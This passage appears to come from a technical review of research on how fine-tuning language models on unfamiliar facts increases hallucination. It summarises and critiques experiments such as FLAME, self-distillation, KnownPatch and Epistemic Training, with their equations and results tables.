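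A model that answers a question wrongly in these tests may still store the fact. Language models often store facts that they fail to produce, so fine-tuning may make a fact harder to recall without erasing it. Neither study distinguishes facts that were erased from facts that became harder to recall.

### Three explanations of the damage

Kaplan and colleagues compare three explanations for why learning a true fact can make a model wrong about another.

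One explanation is that the model learns to imitate answering. Every training example rewards it for producing an answer, even when it has no basis for one, so it learns to answer whether or not it knows. Leo Gao described this problem before the experiments, in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a 2021 post on an online forum for AI alignment. He traced it to human demonstrators who may know more than the model that imitates them. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a related argument in a 2023 talk, according to the news site The Decoder. He compared a language model's knowledge to a graph of linked facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads answers off the graph. The function can't do this for a training question whose answer isn't in the graph.

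According to the capacity explanation, a model has limited room for facts, and new ones replace old ones. According to the interference explanation, a model stores similar things in overlapping ways, so changing its output for one name also changes its output for similar names.

These explanations imply different results for training on invented facts. The researchers made up places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had name-like labels assembled from pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions and the training procedure were otherwise identical. If imitated answering were the cause, both kinds of label should do equal harm, because the facts are new to the model in either case. If capacity were the cause, harm should grow with the number of facts, whatever the places are called.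 If interference were the cause, only the name-like labels should do much harm.

The model learned all the invented facts in every run. With a million name-like places, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. With identifiers in place of the names, it fell by at most 4 points, even with a million of them. Replacing the countries, which were the answers, with invented names or codes changed little, so the harm depends on the subject of the new fact and hardly at all on the answer.

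The researchers then made two intermediate kinds of label by swapping one or two pieces of each name for pieces of identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how closely the model's internal representations of each kind resembled those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. They trained on 10,000 facts for each kind of label.

| Label of the invented place | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on real places |
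|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two pieces swapped | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one piece swapped | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name made only of real pieces | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this ordering by treating the model's store of facts as an associative memory. Each subject has a key, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network, and each answer has a direction *u*. The score of an answer depends on how well the output for a key lines up with the answer's direction. One training step on a new fact changes the score of answer *y* for an old subject by

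change = *η* × ⟨*u*<sub>y</sub>, *u*<sub>new</sub> − *ū*⟩ × ⟨*k*<sub>new</sub>, *k*<sub>old</sub>⟩

The angle brackets measure how far two lists of numbers point the same way. *η* is the size of the training step, *u*<sub>new</sub> is the direction of the new answer, and *ū* is the average direction of the answers the model currently predicts. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the two subjects have similar keys. An identifier's key is less similar to Milan's, so learning that the identifier is in Greece hardly affects Milan. Each change is small, but the changes from thousands of new facts add up, and the model forgets where Milan is once another country's score exceeds Italy's. Facts whose correct answer has only a slightly higher score than the alternatives are forgotten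 first, which would explain why MaybeKnown facts were affected most.

The derivation assumes that the keys stay fixed during training, but in the experiments they moved. The representations of held-out places drifted by about 11% with name-like labels, compared with 5% with identifiers. The equation is therefore used to predict which facts do more harm, but not how much more.

The identifier experiment is strong evidence against the capacity explanation, since a million identifiers also have to be stored. It is weaker evidence against imitated answering, because a model could learn to guess only on questions that resemble its training questions, and a habit of guessing about "Loc_" codes might not carry over to real towns. The two explanations also concern partly different errors. Kaplan and colleagues count mistakes on facts the model used to know. Kang, Wallace and colleagues studied questions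 the model had never been able to answer in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024). They found, as the imitation explanation predicts, that the model's wrong answers tend to resemble the answers given to unfamiliar examples in training. If those examples say "I don't know", the model tends to say so too.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that the loss of accuracy from training on unknown facts can also spread through similar wording. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. Through additional pretraining, they taught a small Qwen model the facts for 2,000 of these people and left the other 1,000 unknown. They therefore controlled exactly what the model knew, which SliCK can only estimate. Training on unknown people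 in one reasoning task lowered accuracy on that task by 26 points. Accuracy fell by 17 to 19 points on variants that shared most of the task's words and by 6 to 7 points on variants with different wording, whether or not the meaning was the same.

Dang and colleagues also measured attention, the weight a network gives to each earlier word as it produces the next one. Models trained on unknown facts gave less attention to the person's name in the question and more to the words around it. Attention to the name fell along with accuracy, and a training penalty on changes in the attention layers' output reduced the damage. A small block of facts could do a lot of harm if the model knew none of the facts of that kind, for example if every university in the training data was new to it. Keeping some known facts of the same kind in the data reduced the harm. The total share of unknown examples, which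 Gekhman and colleagues varied, may therefore be too coarse a guide for a filter.

### Keeping unfamiliar examples without the damage

Filtering avoids the harm but prevents the model from learning the new facts, and teaching it those facts may be the reason for fine-tuning. Several methods instead keep the unfamiliar examples and change how the model learns from them.

Kaplan and colleagues first tried training only part of the network. Attention layers pass information between words, while feed-forward layers process each position separately. According to earlier research, the feed-forward layers hold much of a model's factual knowledge. The table gives the results on the 16,000-fact training set, with training on known facts alone for comparison.

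| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Small added matrices (LoRA) | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Known facts only | None in the data | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers protects old facts because the model learns the question format and almost none of the new facts. The method therefore acts as a filter that needs no labels, but it is less reliable in larger models. In those with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the researchers had to restrict training further, to a single component of the attention layers. The feed-forward result qualifies the findings of Dang and colleagues, because the full damage occurred even with the attention layers frozen. Changes to the attention weights are therefore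 not necessary for the damage, although the pattern of attention can still shift when the layers that feed into it change.

Self-distillation lets the model learn the new facts but penalizes it for changing its other predictions. The researchers train the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learns the format, and keep a frozen copy as the "teacher". Training then continues on all the data with a combined loss:

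loss = task loss + *λ* × distillation loss

The task loss is the ordinary penalty for giving the training answer a low probability. The distillation loss measures how far the model's next-word probabilities have moved from the teacher's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over the positions in the text. The divergence is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows fastest when the model gives a low probability to a word that has a high probability under the teacher. The weight *λ* was 1.

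Suppose the teacher, asked where Bergadena is, gives Italy a probability of 0.6, Spain 0.3 and Greece 0.1, and the training answer is Greece. The task loss alone would push Greece towards 1 and the other answers towards 0. A simplified version of the combined loss is lowest at the average of the two targets: 0.55 for Greece, 0.30 for Italy and 0.15 for Spain. Greece is now the top answer, but Italy is still twice as likely as Spain. The model thus learns the new fact while changing its predictions for similar names less than it would with the task loss alone. The actual method first sharpens both sets of probabilities, which changes the numbers.

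It lost only about 2 points from its peak, compared with 15 under standard training, and learned nearly as many new facts. Methods that limit changes to the network's weights, including LoRA, did much worse. The benefit came from the plausible alternatives. Applying the penalty to just the teacher's 76 most probable word pieces at each position worked as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, but applying it to 76 random ones gave no protection. A higher *λ* protects old facts better but slows the learning of new ones.

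*MixSD* (2026) also tries to keep training close to what the model would produce by itself, but by changing the training text. In its tests, models learned nearly all the new material and kept up to 100% of their earlier ability on other tasks, compared with as little as 1% after standard fine-tuning.

Dang and colleagues changed the order of the examples. Their method, KnownPatch, trains the model on unknown facts first and finishes with a small batch of known ones. When known facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same examples gave lower accuracy. KnownPatch also helped with kinds of fact that the final batch did not cover, so the gain did not come only from relearning what the model had just forgotten. The method takes little extra work, but a developer still has to identify some facts that the model knows.

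Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, use labels from an external check and lower the model's confidence in doubtful words. Each sentence of a training answer has a risk score from 0 (well supported) to 1. A sentence that depends on an earlier one takes over the earlier sentence's risk if that is higher. A mask then picks out the words that state facts, and each of these can receive an extra penalty:

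penalty = *λ* × risk × −log(1 − *p*)

This is the unlikelihood penalty that Huang and colleagues applied to unfaithful summaries, with the weight *λ* and the risk score added; *p* is again the model's probability for the word. PRISM adds the penalty to ordinary training on the same word, so the model still learns the word but with less confidence. The penalty applies only if the word is already the model's most probable one and would remain so after its probability is multiplied by 1 − risk and the other words take up the difference. For example, if *p* is 0.8, the runner-up is at 0.1 and the risk is 0.3, the word would drop to 0.56 and the runner-up would rise to 0.22, so the penalty applies. At a risk of 0.8, the runner-up would overtake the word, so there is no penalty. Oddly, this means that a sentence with the maximum risk of 1 is never penalized.

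The gains were small. Average scores on three factual tests rose from 74.0 to 74.5 in a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, from 73.0 to 75.7 in one with 8 billion, and from 71.5 to 72.9 in Llama 3.1 8B. In the smallest model, two of the four values of *λ* tested gave scores below standard training, so its half-point gain could be due to chance. Two of the three tests also included retrieved passages in the prompt, so they partly measure reading. PRISM's labels mark poorly supported content whether or not the model knows it, so the results provide little evidence about unfamiliar facts.

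### Ordinary instruction data

Because real training data rarely consists of single facts, Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions with machine-written answers. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged the examples that contain facts and turned those facts into short questions. The researchers then used SliCK to identify the held-out questions that the Qwen model answered reliably before training. They used the flags only to build this test and trained all the models on the unfiltered data.

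| | Accuracy on known facts, end of training | Change from the peak | Change from before training | Answers preferred by a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.5% | −7.4 points | −2.6 points | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | −1.7 points | +3.1 points | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 86.0% | −0.9 points | +4.3 points | 47.2% |

The fall of 7.4 points is measured from 86.9%, the highest accuracy any model reached, which came after three epochs of standard training. Compared with the model before fine-tuning, standard training lost only 2.6 points. On a test of 229 questions, that loss is 6 questions, and the gap between standard training and self-distillation is 13. The direction agrees with the controlled experiments, but the sample is too small to estimate the size of the effect precisely. Stopping after three epochs would have avoided the loss, as Gekhman and colleagues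 would predict. The researchers did not train a model with the flagged examples removed, so the test does not show what a filter would have achieved.

Becker and colleagues came closer to testing a filter on instruction data. They made three versions of one set of long answers, keeping only claims known to the model, equal numbers of known and unknown claims, or only unknown claims. Each version had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. They then asked the models for 500 biographies.

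| Known claims in the training answers | Refusals | Supported claims in total | Share of claims supported, refusals left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Training only on known claims again gave the most accurate answers. Gekhman and colleagues had found a linear relationship, but here accuracy fell 12 points when the share of known claims dropped from 100% to 50%, then barely changed between 50% and 0%. A filter that removes only some of the unknown claims might therefore do little to improve accuracy in long answers. The researchers did not control for the length of the training answers, which had 16.5 claims each on average in the 100% version and 12.6 in the 0% version.

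The refusals support the imitation explanation. All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one trained on known claims refused often. A likely reason is that its training data was consistent, with answers when enough known claims were left and refusals when too few were. The other two models were also trained on confident answers built on unknown claims, so lack of knowledge was no longer a signal to refuse. Kaplan and colleagues could not have observed this effect, because their question sets contained no refusals.

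### Models fine-tuned on scientific text

Scientific papers are full of specialised facts, so fine-tuning on them might cause the same damage. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) compared seven science-tuned models with the general models they were built on. Each model wrote a paragraph of about 200 words on each of 2,500 scientific concepts and then gave references for it. The first score measures how well a survey paper on the concept supports the claims, with a deduction for very short answers. The second measures how well web search results support the claims, and also rises with the number of supported claims. The third measures how many of the references exist. All three run from 0 to 1, and each cell gives the general model's score followed by the science-tuned model's.

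| Science-tuned model | Support in survey paper | Support in web search | References that exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciTulu 7B | 0.63, 0.63 | Not measured | 0.06, 0.01 |
| SciTulu 70B | 0.66, 0.66 | 0.66, 0.65 | 0.30, 0.18 |
| OpenScholar 8B | 0.65, 0.63 | 0.60, 0.63 | 0.40, 0.33 |
| SciLitLLM 7B | 0.65, 0.60 | 0.59, 0.55 | 0.25, 0.21 |
| SciLitLLM 14B | 0.67, 0.60 | Not measured | 0.32, 0.28 |
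| S1-Base 8B | 0.67, 0.61 | Not measured | 0.27, 0.16 |
| S1-Base 32B | 0.66, 0.61 | Not measured | 0.37, 0.23 |

The science-tuned models did worse overall, which is consistent with the question-answering experiments. They all invented more references, and the four SciLitLLM and S1-Base models lost 5 to 7 points of support in the survey papers. They also wrote slightly more assertively while assigning lower probabilities to their own words. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning taught the models the tone of scientific writing without the knowledge behind it. This resembles imitated answering.

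However, training on specialised text evidently doesn't always make a model's claims less accurate. The SciTulu models made about as many supported claims as their general counterparts, and OpenScholar did better on the web search measure but worse on the survey measure. The researchers think OpenScholar benefited from being designed for use with retrieved documents.

This comparison can't show whether unfamiliar facts caused the losses, because nobody sorted the training texts into known and unknown, and the models differ in data and training methods as well as subject matter. The scores are also uncertain. Human annotators agreed with the web search measure on 69% of claims and with the survey measure on 61%, which is barely better than chance for that measure. The decline in references is firmer evidence, because the automatic check matched a person's judgment on 90% of the citations in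 a small sample. But inventing a reference is a different error from forgetting a fact, and none of the question-answering experiments measured invented references.

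## FLAME: when more accurate training answers made a model less accurate

If true but unfamiliar facts can harm a model, a developer who looks things up to improve training answers may make the model worse. Lin, Gao and colleagues at the University of Waterloo, Carnegie Mellon University and Meta tested this on biographies in *FLAME* (2024), then designed a training method based on the result. All their models were versions of Meta's Llama 2 (2023), with 7 billion parameters in the pilot study and 70 billion in the main experiments.

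### The pilot study on biographies

The researchers had the pretrained 7-billion-parameter model write ten biographies of each of 495 people. It wrote one set with ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia in the prompt and another without them. Both prompts included five sample biographies by a larger chat model. The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set and asked both copies for biographies of 183 other people.

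FLAME also tested two versions of preference tuning (DPO). One used pairs of biographies written without retrieved passages and preferred the more accurate of the two. The other always preferred a biography written with retrieved passages to one written without them.

| Model | Factual precision | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, unaided | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Pretrained, with retrieved passages | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
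| SFT on unaided answers | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on answers written with passages | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, more accurate unaided answer preferred | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, answer written with passages preferred | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The first two rows indicate how accurate the training answers were, although the scores are for answers about the 183 test people. Retrieval made the answers 16 points more accurate, but the model fine-tuned on them was 2 points less accurate than the one fine-tuned on unaided answers. With preference tuning, the gap in favour of unaided answers was 18 points.

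The 2-point difference could easily be due to chance. Lin and colleagues report no error bars, but if precision varies between biographies with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the difference is also about 2 points. Still, a 16-point advantage in the training answers produced no visible benefit. The gap after preference tuning is much too large to be explained by which people the test biographies were about.

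### Unfamiliar facts or something else

Lin and colleagues think the retrieved passages introduced facts the model did not know, so training encouraged it to state things it did not know. They did not check which claims the model already knew, so their explanation depends on ruling out other differences between the two sets of answers.

Length probably doesn't explain the SFT result. For the people in the test, answers written with passages averaged 34.5 claims and unaided answers averaged 36.4. The two fine-tuned models also wrote similar amounts, although the researchers didn't fix the length.

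After preference tuning, however, the model trained to prefer answers written with passages made 47.6 claims per biography, a third more than the other model. Longer answers tend to be less accurate, but *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that precision in biographies fell only from about 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at around 500. The fall may be larger in a weaker model such as Llama 2 7B. The model trained to prefer answers written with passages also made fewer correct claims, 12.7 compared with 15.4, and extra length alone would not reduce that number.

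Writing style is harder to rule out as a cause. The same pretrained model was given sample biographies and wrote both sets of answers, so the general format was probably similar. But a model with Wikipedia passages in its prompt can copy their wording and their many exact dates and names. Training on such answers could teach a model to supply exact details whether or not it has learned them. This overlaps with the researchers' explanation, because exact details are the facts a model is least likely to have learned.

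The problem is greater in preference tuning. In one version, the model wrote every preferred answer with passages and every rejected answer without them, so training rewarded any consistent difference between the two sets of answers, including style. In the other version, both answers in each pair came from the same source. A fairer test would also have ranked answers written with passages against each other.

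*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* includes a better-controlled comparison between models trained on Wikipedia text and models trained on their own biographies with the unsupported claims removed. Both training sets were largely accurate and had the same number of claims per person. The same language model rewrote both, which should have reduced differences in style. Llama 2 7B Chat reached 60.5% precision after training on its own supported claims and 32.9% after training on claims from Wikipedia. Even training on a random selection of its own claims gave 42.2%.

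Length and style are therefore unlikely to be the full explanation. However, training on the Wikipedia text ran for ten times as many steps, and Gekhman and colleagues found that unfamiliar facts do more harm as training continues. The comparison may therefore exaggerate the harm from Wikipedia text. The most direct support for the explanation that unfamiliar facts cause the harm is still Becker and colleagues' experiment, which varied the share of known claims.

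### How FLAME builds its training data

The main experiments extend the idea to a general assistant, which also has to write stories and give advice. The standard procedure, used for comparison, starts with SFT on 3,200 instructions with human answers from Open Assistant, the collection Becker and colleagues also used. The second stage is preference tuning on answers the model itself has scored for helpfulness. FLAME changes both stages for instructions that call for facts.

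1. **Sorting the instructions.** The model from the standard SFT stage receives each instruction and answers yes or no to whether a reply needs factual knowledge from Wikipedia. A request for a brief history of coffee does, and a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon does not. The model classified 1,013 of the 3,200 instructions as factual. The boundary is sometimes odd, since a request to solve a cubic equation counted as factual.

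2. **Choosing answers for SFT.** Other instructions keep their human answers. For each factual instruction, the pretrained model writes ten answers after seeing the five most similar instructions with their human answers. The human answers thus show it the format, while the facts come mostly from its own knowledge. Nobody checks the new answers, so they can contain errors.

3. **Making helpfulness pairs.** The fine-tuned model writes four answers to each of about 20,000 additional instructions and scores them from 1 to 5. The highest-scoring answer is paired with the lowest-scoring one, which gives 18,603 pairs.

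4. **Making factuality pairs.** For factual instructions, a small language model splits the same answers into atomic claims. Another small model receives each claim with ten retrieved Wikipedia passages and labels it true or false. The answer with the largest share of true claims is preferred to the one with the smallest. The researchers discard a pair if the two helpfulness scores differ by more than half a point. This leaves 4,211 pairs.

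5. **Combining the pairs.** Preference tuning draws equally from both sets, so the model sees each factuality pair about four times as often as each helpfulness pair.

FLAME therefore uses retrieved text to grade answers but not to write them. The preferred answer may be more accurate than the rejected one, but both come from the model's own knowledge.

The grading is imprecise. The checker searches for passages using the instruction instead of the individual claim, so the passages may not cover a true detail. The researchers ranked answers by the number of errors the checker found, and again by the number human annotators found. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. Checking whole sentences instead of atomic claims lowered it to 0.25.

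### Results with each component removed

Lin and colleagues measured factual precision on the 183 biographies and on two sets of more varied requests, Alpaca Fact and FAVA. Alpaca Fact consists of the 241 factual instructions in AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and FAVA has 141 instructions that require knowledge. To measure helpfulness, they used a GPT-4 model to compare a new model's answers to all 805 AlpacaEval instructions with those from the standard procedure. A win rate above 50% means the GPT-4 model picked the new model's answers more often.

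| SFT answers | Preference pairs | Biographies | Alpaca Fact | FAVA | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | None | 44.7% | 38.6% | 54.4% | 27.1% |
| Human | Helpfulness (standard procedure) | 42.3% | 41.6% | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Human | Factuality | 47.1% | 48.2% | 57.9% | 40.8% |
| Human | Both | 44.9% | 45.0% | 56.4% | 51.7% |
| FLAME | None | 49.5% | 41.4% | 54.2% | 29.1% |
| FLAME | Helpfulness | 46.3% | 43.9% | 55.0% | 50.4% |
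| FLAME | Both (full method) | 47.9% | 48.7% | 58.9% | 51.2% |

The full method was 5.6 to 7.1 points more accurate than the standard procedure and about as helpful. It made slightly fewer claims overall but more correct ones, so the gain in accuracy did not come only from saying less. In biographies, correct claims rose from 24.6 to 25.9 and wrong ones fell from 35.0 to 28.5. The other two tests showed the same pattern.

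Both changes contributed. Using human answers in the SFT stage lowered the full method's score by 2.5 to 3.7 points. Leaving out the factuality pairs lowered it by 1.6 points on biographies and by about 4 to 5 points on the other tests. The researchers tested removing the helpfulness pairs only on the version with human SFT answers. Its precision rose by 1.5 to 3.2 points, but its win rate fell from 51.7% to 40.8%.

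Helpfulness pairs improve the win rate partly by making answers longer and more detailed. When the researchers added them to standard SFT, biographies gained an average of 3.5 correct claims and 8.2 wrong ones. Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 70B had a win rate of 66.2% but a precision of 33.2% on biographies.

Sorting the instructions mainly protects helpfulness. When each SFT instruction was instead paired at random with either a human answer or one of the model's own, biography precision fell from 49.5% to 48.4%, and the win rate against standard SFT fell from 51.2% to 47.6%. A second test applied preference tuning to the version with human SFT answers. Using factuality pairs for every instruction raised biography precision from 45.0% to 46.8% but lowered the win rate from 51.7% to 46.8%.

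FLAME also tested excluding sentences that need no checking, such as "Of course." This lowered biography precision to 42.9%, probably because the model often misclassified which sentences stated facts.

FLAME's SFT stage by itself made the model say less. Compared with SFT on human answers, it reduced wrong claims per biography from 26.8 to 19.5, but correct claims also fell, from 21.1 to 19.9. It did not improve results on FAVA. The pretrained model, given sample biographies in the prompt, was 53.1% accurate, higher than any fine-tuned version, but it made only 29 claims per biography, compared with 54 for the full method.

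The benefits did not extend to short answers. The full FLAME method and the standard procedure scored within a point of each other on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. FLAME did better on written answers to the same test, but those scores measured word overlap with reference answers and seem to depend on answer length. FLAME scored slightly lower than the standard procedure on tests of general knowledge (69.1% versus 69.3%) and school mathematics (58.2% versus 59.3%).

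### Replications in 2026

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained the standard and FLAME versions of Llama 2 70B. They had to build their own code and scoring models because the original researchers had not released theirs.

| Full FLAME compared with the standard procedure | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Biography precision | +5.6 points | +2.6 points |
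| Alpaca Fact precision | +7.1 points | +2.5 points |
| FAVA precision | +6.0 points | −0.6 points |
| Win rate | 51.2% | 37.7% |

The improvement on biographies was about half as large as in the original, and the FLAME model was clearly less helpful than the standard one. FLAME's SFT stage raised biography precision by only 0.7 points, versus 4.8 in the original. Most of FLAME's remaining advantage arose during preference tuning, which lowered precision by 2.3 points in the standard procedure and by 0.4 in FLAME.

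The replication doesn't show why the results were weaker. Amatya and colleagues used different scoring models, a different retrieval system and a newer GPT-4 judge. Their FLAME SFT data also lacked the examples that the original study used to teach the model to score answers. They trained each version only once, so they could not measure the variation between runs.

Becker and colleagues tested only the SFT stage, on Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters. They also used WildHalu, a set of 500 real-world subjects, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. The table gives the share of claims that were supported, excluding refusals.

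| SFT answers | Biographies | WildHalu |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 36.0% | 76.6% |
| FLAME | 34.0% | 73.0% |
| Model's own, unsupported claims removed | 42.3% | 80.1% |

Training on the model's own answers helped only after the researchers checked them against Wikipedia and removed unsupported claims. A small model probably makes more errors in its unaided answers than Llama 2 70B does, so training it on unchecked answers may be riskier. The model trained on checked answers made fewer supported claims in biographies than FLAME did (3,663 compared with 5,066), so part of its higher precision may come from saying less.

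Amatya and colleagues also applied FLAME to the version of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. Precision fell from 35.1% to 33.8% on biographies and rose from 61.8% to 62.1% on Alpaca Fact, but neither change was statistically significant. This was a poor test of FLAME's central idea, because the researchers reused factual answers written by Llama 2 70B, which could contain facts the smaller model did not know.

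## Epistemic Training: checking claims against documents or against the model's own beliefs

In FLAME's pilot study, answers written with retrieved passages differed from unaided answers in several ways. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, by researchers at the University of Washington and Stanford, varies two choices separately. The training text can be gold text from Wikipedia or the model's own writing, and the check on its claims can be external or internal. The researchers use the name Epistemic Training for training on the model's own writing with the internal check. They count a claim as a hallucination if the reference document does not support it.

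### One document through the pipeline

One subject in the study is actinic keratosis, a scaly patch of skin, caused by sun damage, that can become cancer. The gold text is its Wikipedia article. To get the model's own text, the researchers ask the model to write an expert-level paragraph on the term, with numerical details, and sample ten versions.

Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, splits each sentence into atomic claims. One of the two checks then labels each claim as supported or unsupported, but claims from the gold text skip the external check because the researchers assume they are true. Llama 3 8B merges the claims that pass into a paragraph, under instructions to add or remove nothing. If no claims pass, a refusal takes their place.

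The four paragraphs on actinic keratosis differ mostly in how specific they are.

| Text | Check | Risk of cancer | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | External (assumed true) | Up to 20% if untreated | Not mentioned |
| Wikipedia | Internal | Some risk if untreated | See a dermatologist |
| Model's own | External | Some risk | Two named drugs, freezing, surgery |
| Model's own | Internal | Some risk | "Treatment options are available" |

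Splitting and merging introduce some errors. The researchers ran biographies of their test subjects through the pipeline, and Wikipedia supported 94.4% of the resulting claims for Mistral and 92.7% for Llama 2. A perfect pipeline would have reached 100%. They read 20 of the faulty samples and traced five of the errors to the merging step.

### The entailment test and the probe

The external check is MiniCheck, the 770-million-parameter classifier, which passes a claim if it estimates a probability above 50% that the document supports the claim. For a biography, it compares each claim with the person's whole Wikipedia page.

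*MiniCheck* (2024) trains its classifier on 14,000 examples made with GPT models and 21,000 difficult examples from an existing entailment dataset. One method of making the examples starts by splitting a human-written claim into single facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only when combined. It then wrote one document containing all the sentences and other documents with one sentence missing, which usually no longer support the claim. These examples teach the classifier to combine information from different parts of a text. On human-labelled biography claims, the classifier was about as accurate as GPT-4o.

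The internal check uses no document. The model reads the original prompt followed by one claim, such as a request for a biography of George Washington and then "His mother remarried." The researchers record the hidden state at the claim's last word piece in layer 15, near the middle of the network. This is a list *h* of several thousand numbers. The probe is a logistic regression, which gives each number a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability:

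probability of support = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−*w*·*h*</sup>)

Here *w*·*h* is the sum of the numbers in *h*, each multiplied by its weight. A sum of 1.2 gives a probability of 0.77, so the claim passes. Any negative sum gives a probability below 0.5, so the claim fails.

A more complex classifier might score better, but it would be harder to interpret. *Grounding Probes* (2026), which also uses logistic regression to detect hallucinations, notes that a linear probe can only recover what the hidden states already encode linearly. A probe with several layers could instead compute the answer itself.

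The probe learns its weights from MiniCheck's verdicts on a separate set of subjects, so the internal check imitates the external one without access to the document. The researchers still call it internal because, for new subjects, it can use only the model's hidden states. The probe also needs fewer reference documents. For biographies, it needed pages for 250 people to filter text about 7,207 others. The reduction was smaller for medical terms, where it needed 199 articles to filter text about 500 terms.

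### Design and results

The researchers fine-tuned three chat-tuned models with about 7 billion parameters each: Mistral 7B Instruct, Llama 2 7B Chat and Google's Gemma 7B. They tested each on biographies of 932 people, plot summaries of 301 books and films, and explanations of 100 medical terms, none of which were in the training data. Each model wrote five answers to every test prompt, and MiniCheck labelled the claims in them. Using MiniCheck as both filter and scorer should, if anything, favour the models trained on claims that passed its check.

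The probe rejects more claims than MiniCheck, so the researchers equalised the number of claims for each subject across conditions. They kept the claims with the highest MiniCheck scores or probe probabilities. For gold text without the probe, they kept the earliest claims in the article.

They also trained models on the same number of claims picked at random from the model's own text. If the improvement came only from shorter training answers, this random filter would work as well as the real ones. The table gives factual precision in percent, averaged over three runs.

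| Model and subject | Untuned | Gold text | Gold text, probe | Own text, random | Own text, MiniCheck | Own text, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, biographies | 29.6 | 54.9 | 66.9 | 53.4 | 69.5 | 76.6 |
| Mistral, plots | 13.6 | 34.4 | 64.8 | 52.1 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
| Mistral, medical | 34.6 | 56.8 | 64.1 | 41.1 | 60.9 | 68.8 |
| Llama 2, biographies | 31.6 | 32.9 | None | 42.2 | 60.5 | 65.9 |
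| Llama 2, plots | 47.4 | 25.8 | 37.3 | 50.5 | 59.1 | 59.2 |
| Llama 2, medical | 33.2 | 48.9 | 54.7 | 41.2 | 57.9 | 65.1 |
| Gemma, biographies | 25.5 | 36.2 | 42.6 | 43.3 | 57.8 | 62.1 |
| Gemma, plots | 28.7 | 21.4 | 36.9 | 34.5 | 50.9 | 52.3 |
| Gemma, medical | 43.6 | 44.1 | 54.8 | 47.9 | 54.6 | 60.7 |

Epistemic Training had the highest precision in every row, on average 33 points above the untuned model. Random filtering gained 13 points, choosing the claims with MiniCheck added another 15, and using the probe instead of MiniCheck added 5 more. Checking claims instead of filtering them at random therefore mattered more than whether the check used documents or hidden states.

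The probe's advantage over MiniCheck was clearest on biographies, where it was 4 to 7 points. On plots it was negligible for Llama 2 and small for Gemma. On medical terms it was 6 to 8 points, but the models trained with the probe also declined to answer more often. Mistral, for example, declined 18% of the medical prompts after training with the probe and 3% after training with MiniCheck. These rates varied widely between runs.

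### Why gold text did worse

Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text lowered the precision of Llama 2 and Gemma on plots, although the researchers treated every claim in the text as true. In six of the nine table rows, it also did worse than fine-tuning on a random selection of the model's own claims, many of which were false. This agrees with FLAME's result that more accurate training answers can make a model less accurate.

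The researchers suspect that gold text contains facts the model doesn't know well. They cite *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024), which showed that training on little-known facts can teach a model to ignore the name in a question and give a generic, plausible answer. This can happen even if the model saw the facts in pretraining.

Filtering the gold text with a probe supports this explanation. The filtering raised precision by 6 to 30 points in all eight cases where it left a usable training set. The gold text is assumed to be true, so the gain can't come from removing false statements. For Llama 2 on biographies, the probe rejected every claim and left nothing to train on.

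The gain may have other explanations. Unfiltered gold text kept the first claims in each article, which in a biography often include exact dates and places, while filtering with the probe could select claims from anywhere in the text and tended to keep vaguer ones. It is also unclear what a probe can learn from gold text, because a Wikipedia page supports nearly every claim taken from it, leaving few unsupported examples. The tenfold difference in training steps also complicates the comparison between gold text and the model's own text.

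### How many supported claims remain

Fine-tuning made Mistral's biographies much shorter. The untuned model made 63.1 claims per biography and declined 1.2% of the prompts. After Epistemic Training, it made 10.5 claims and declined 29.3%. A rough estimate of the supported claims that a user gets per prompt is:

supported claims per prompt = (1 − abstention rate) × claims per answer × precision

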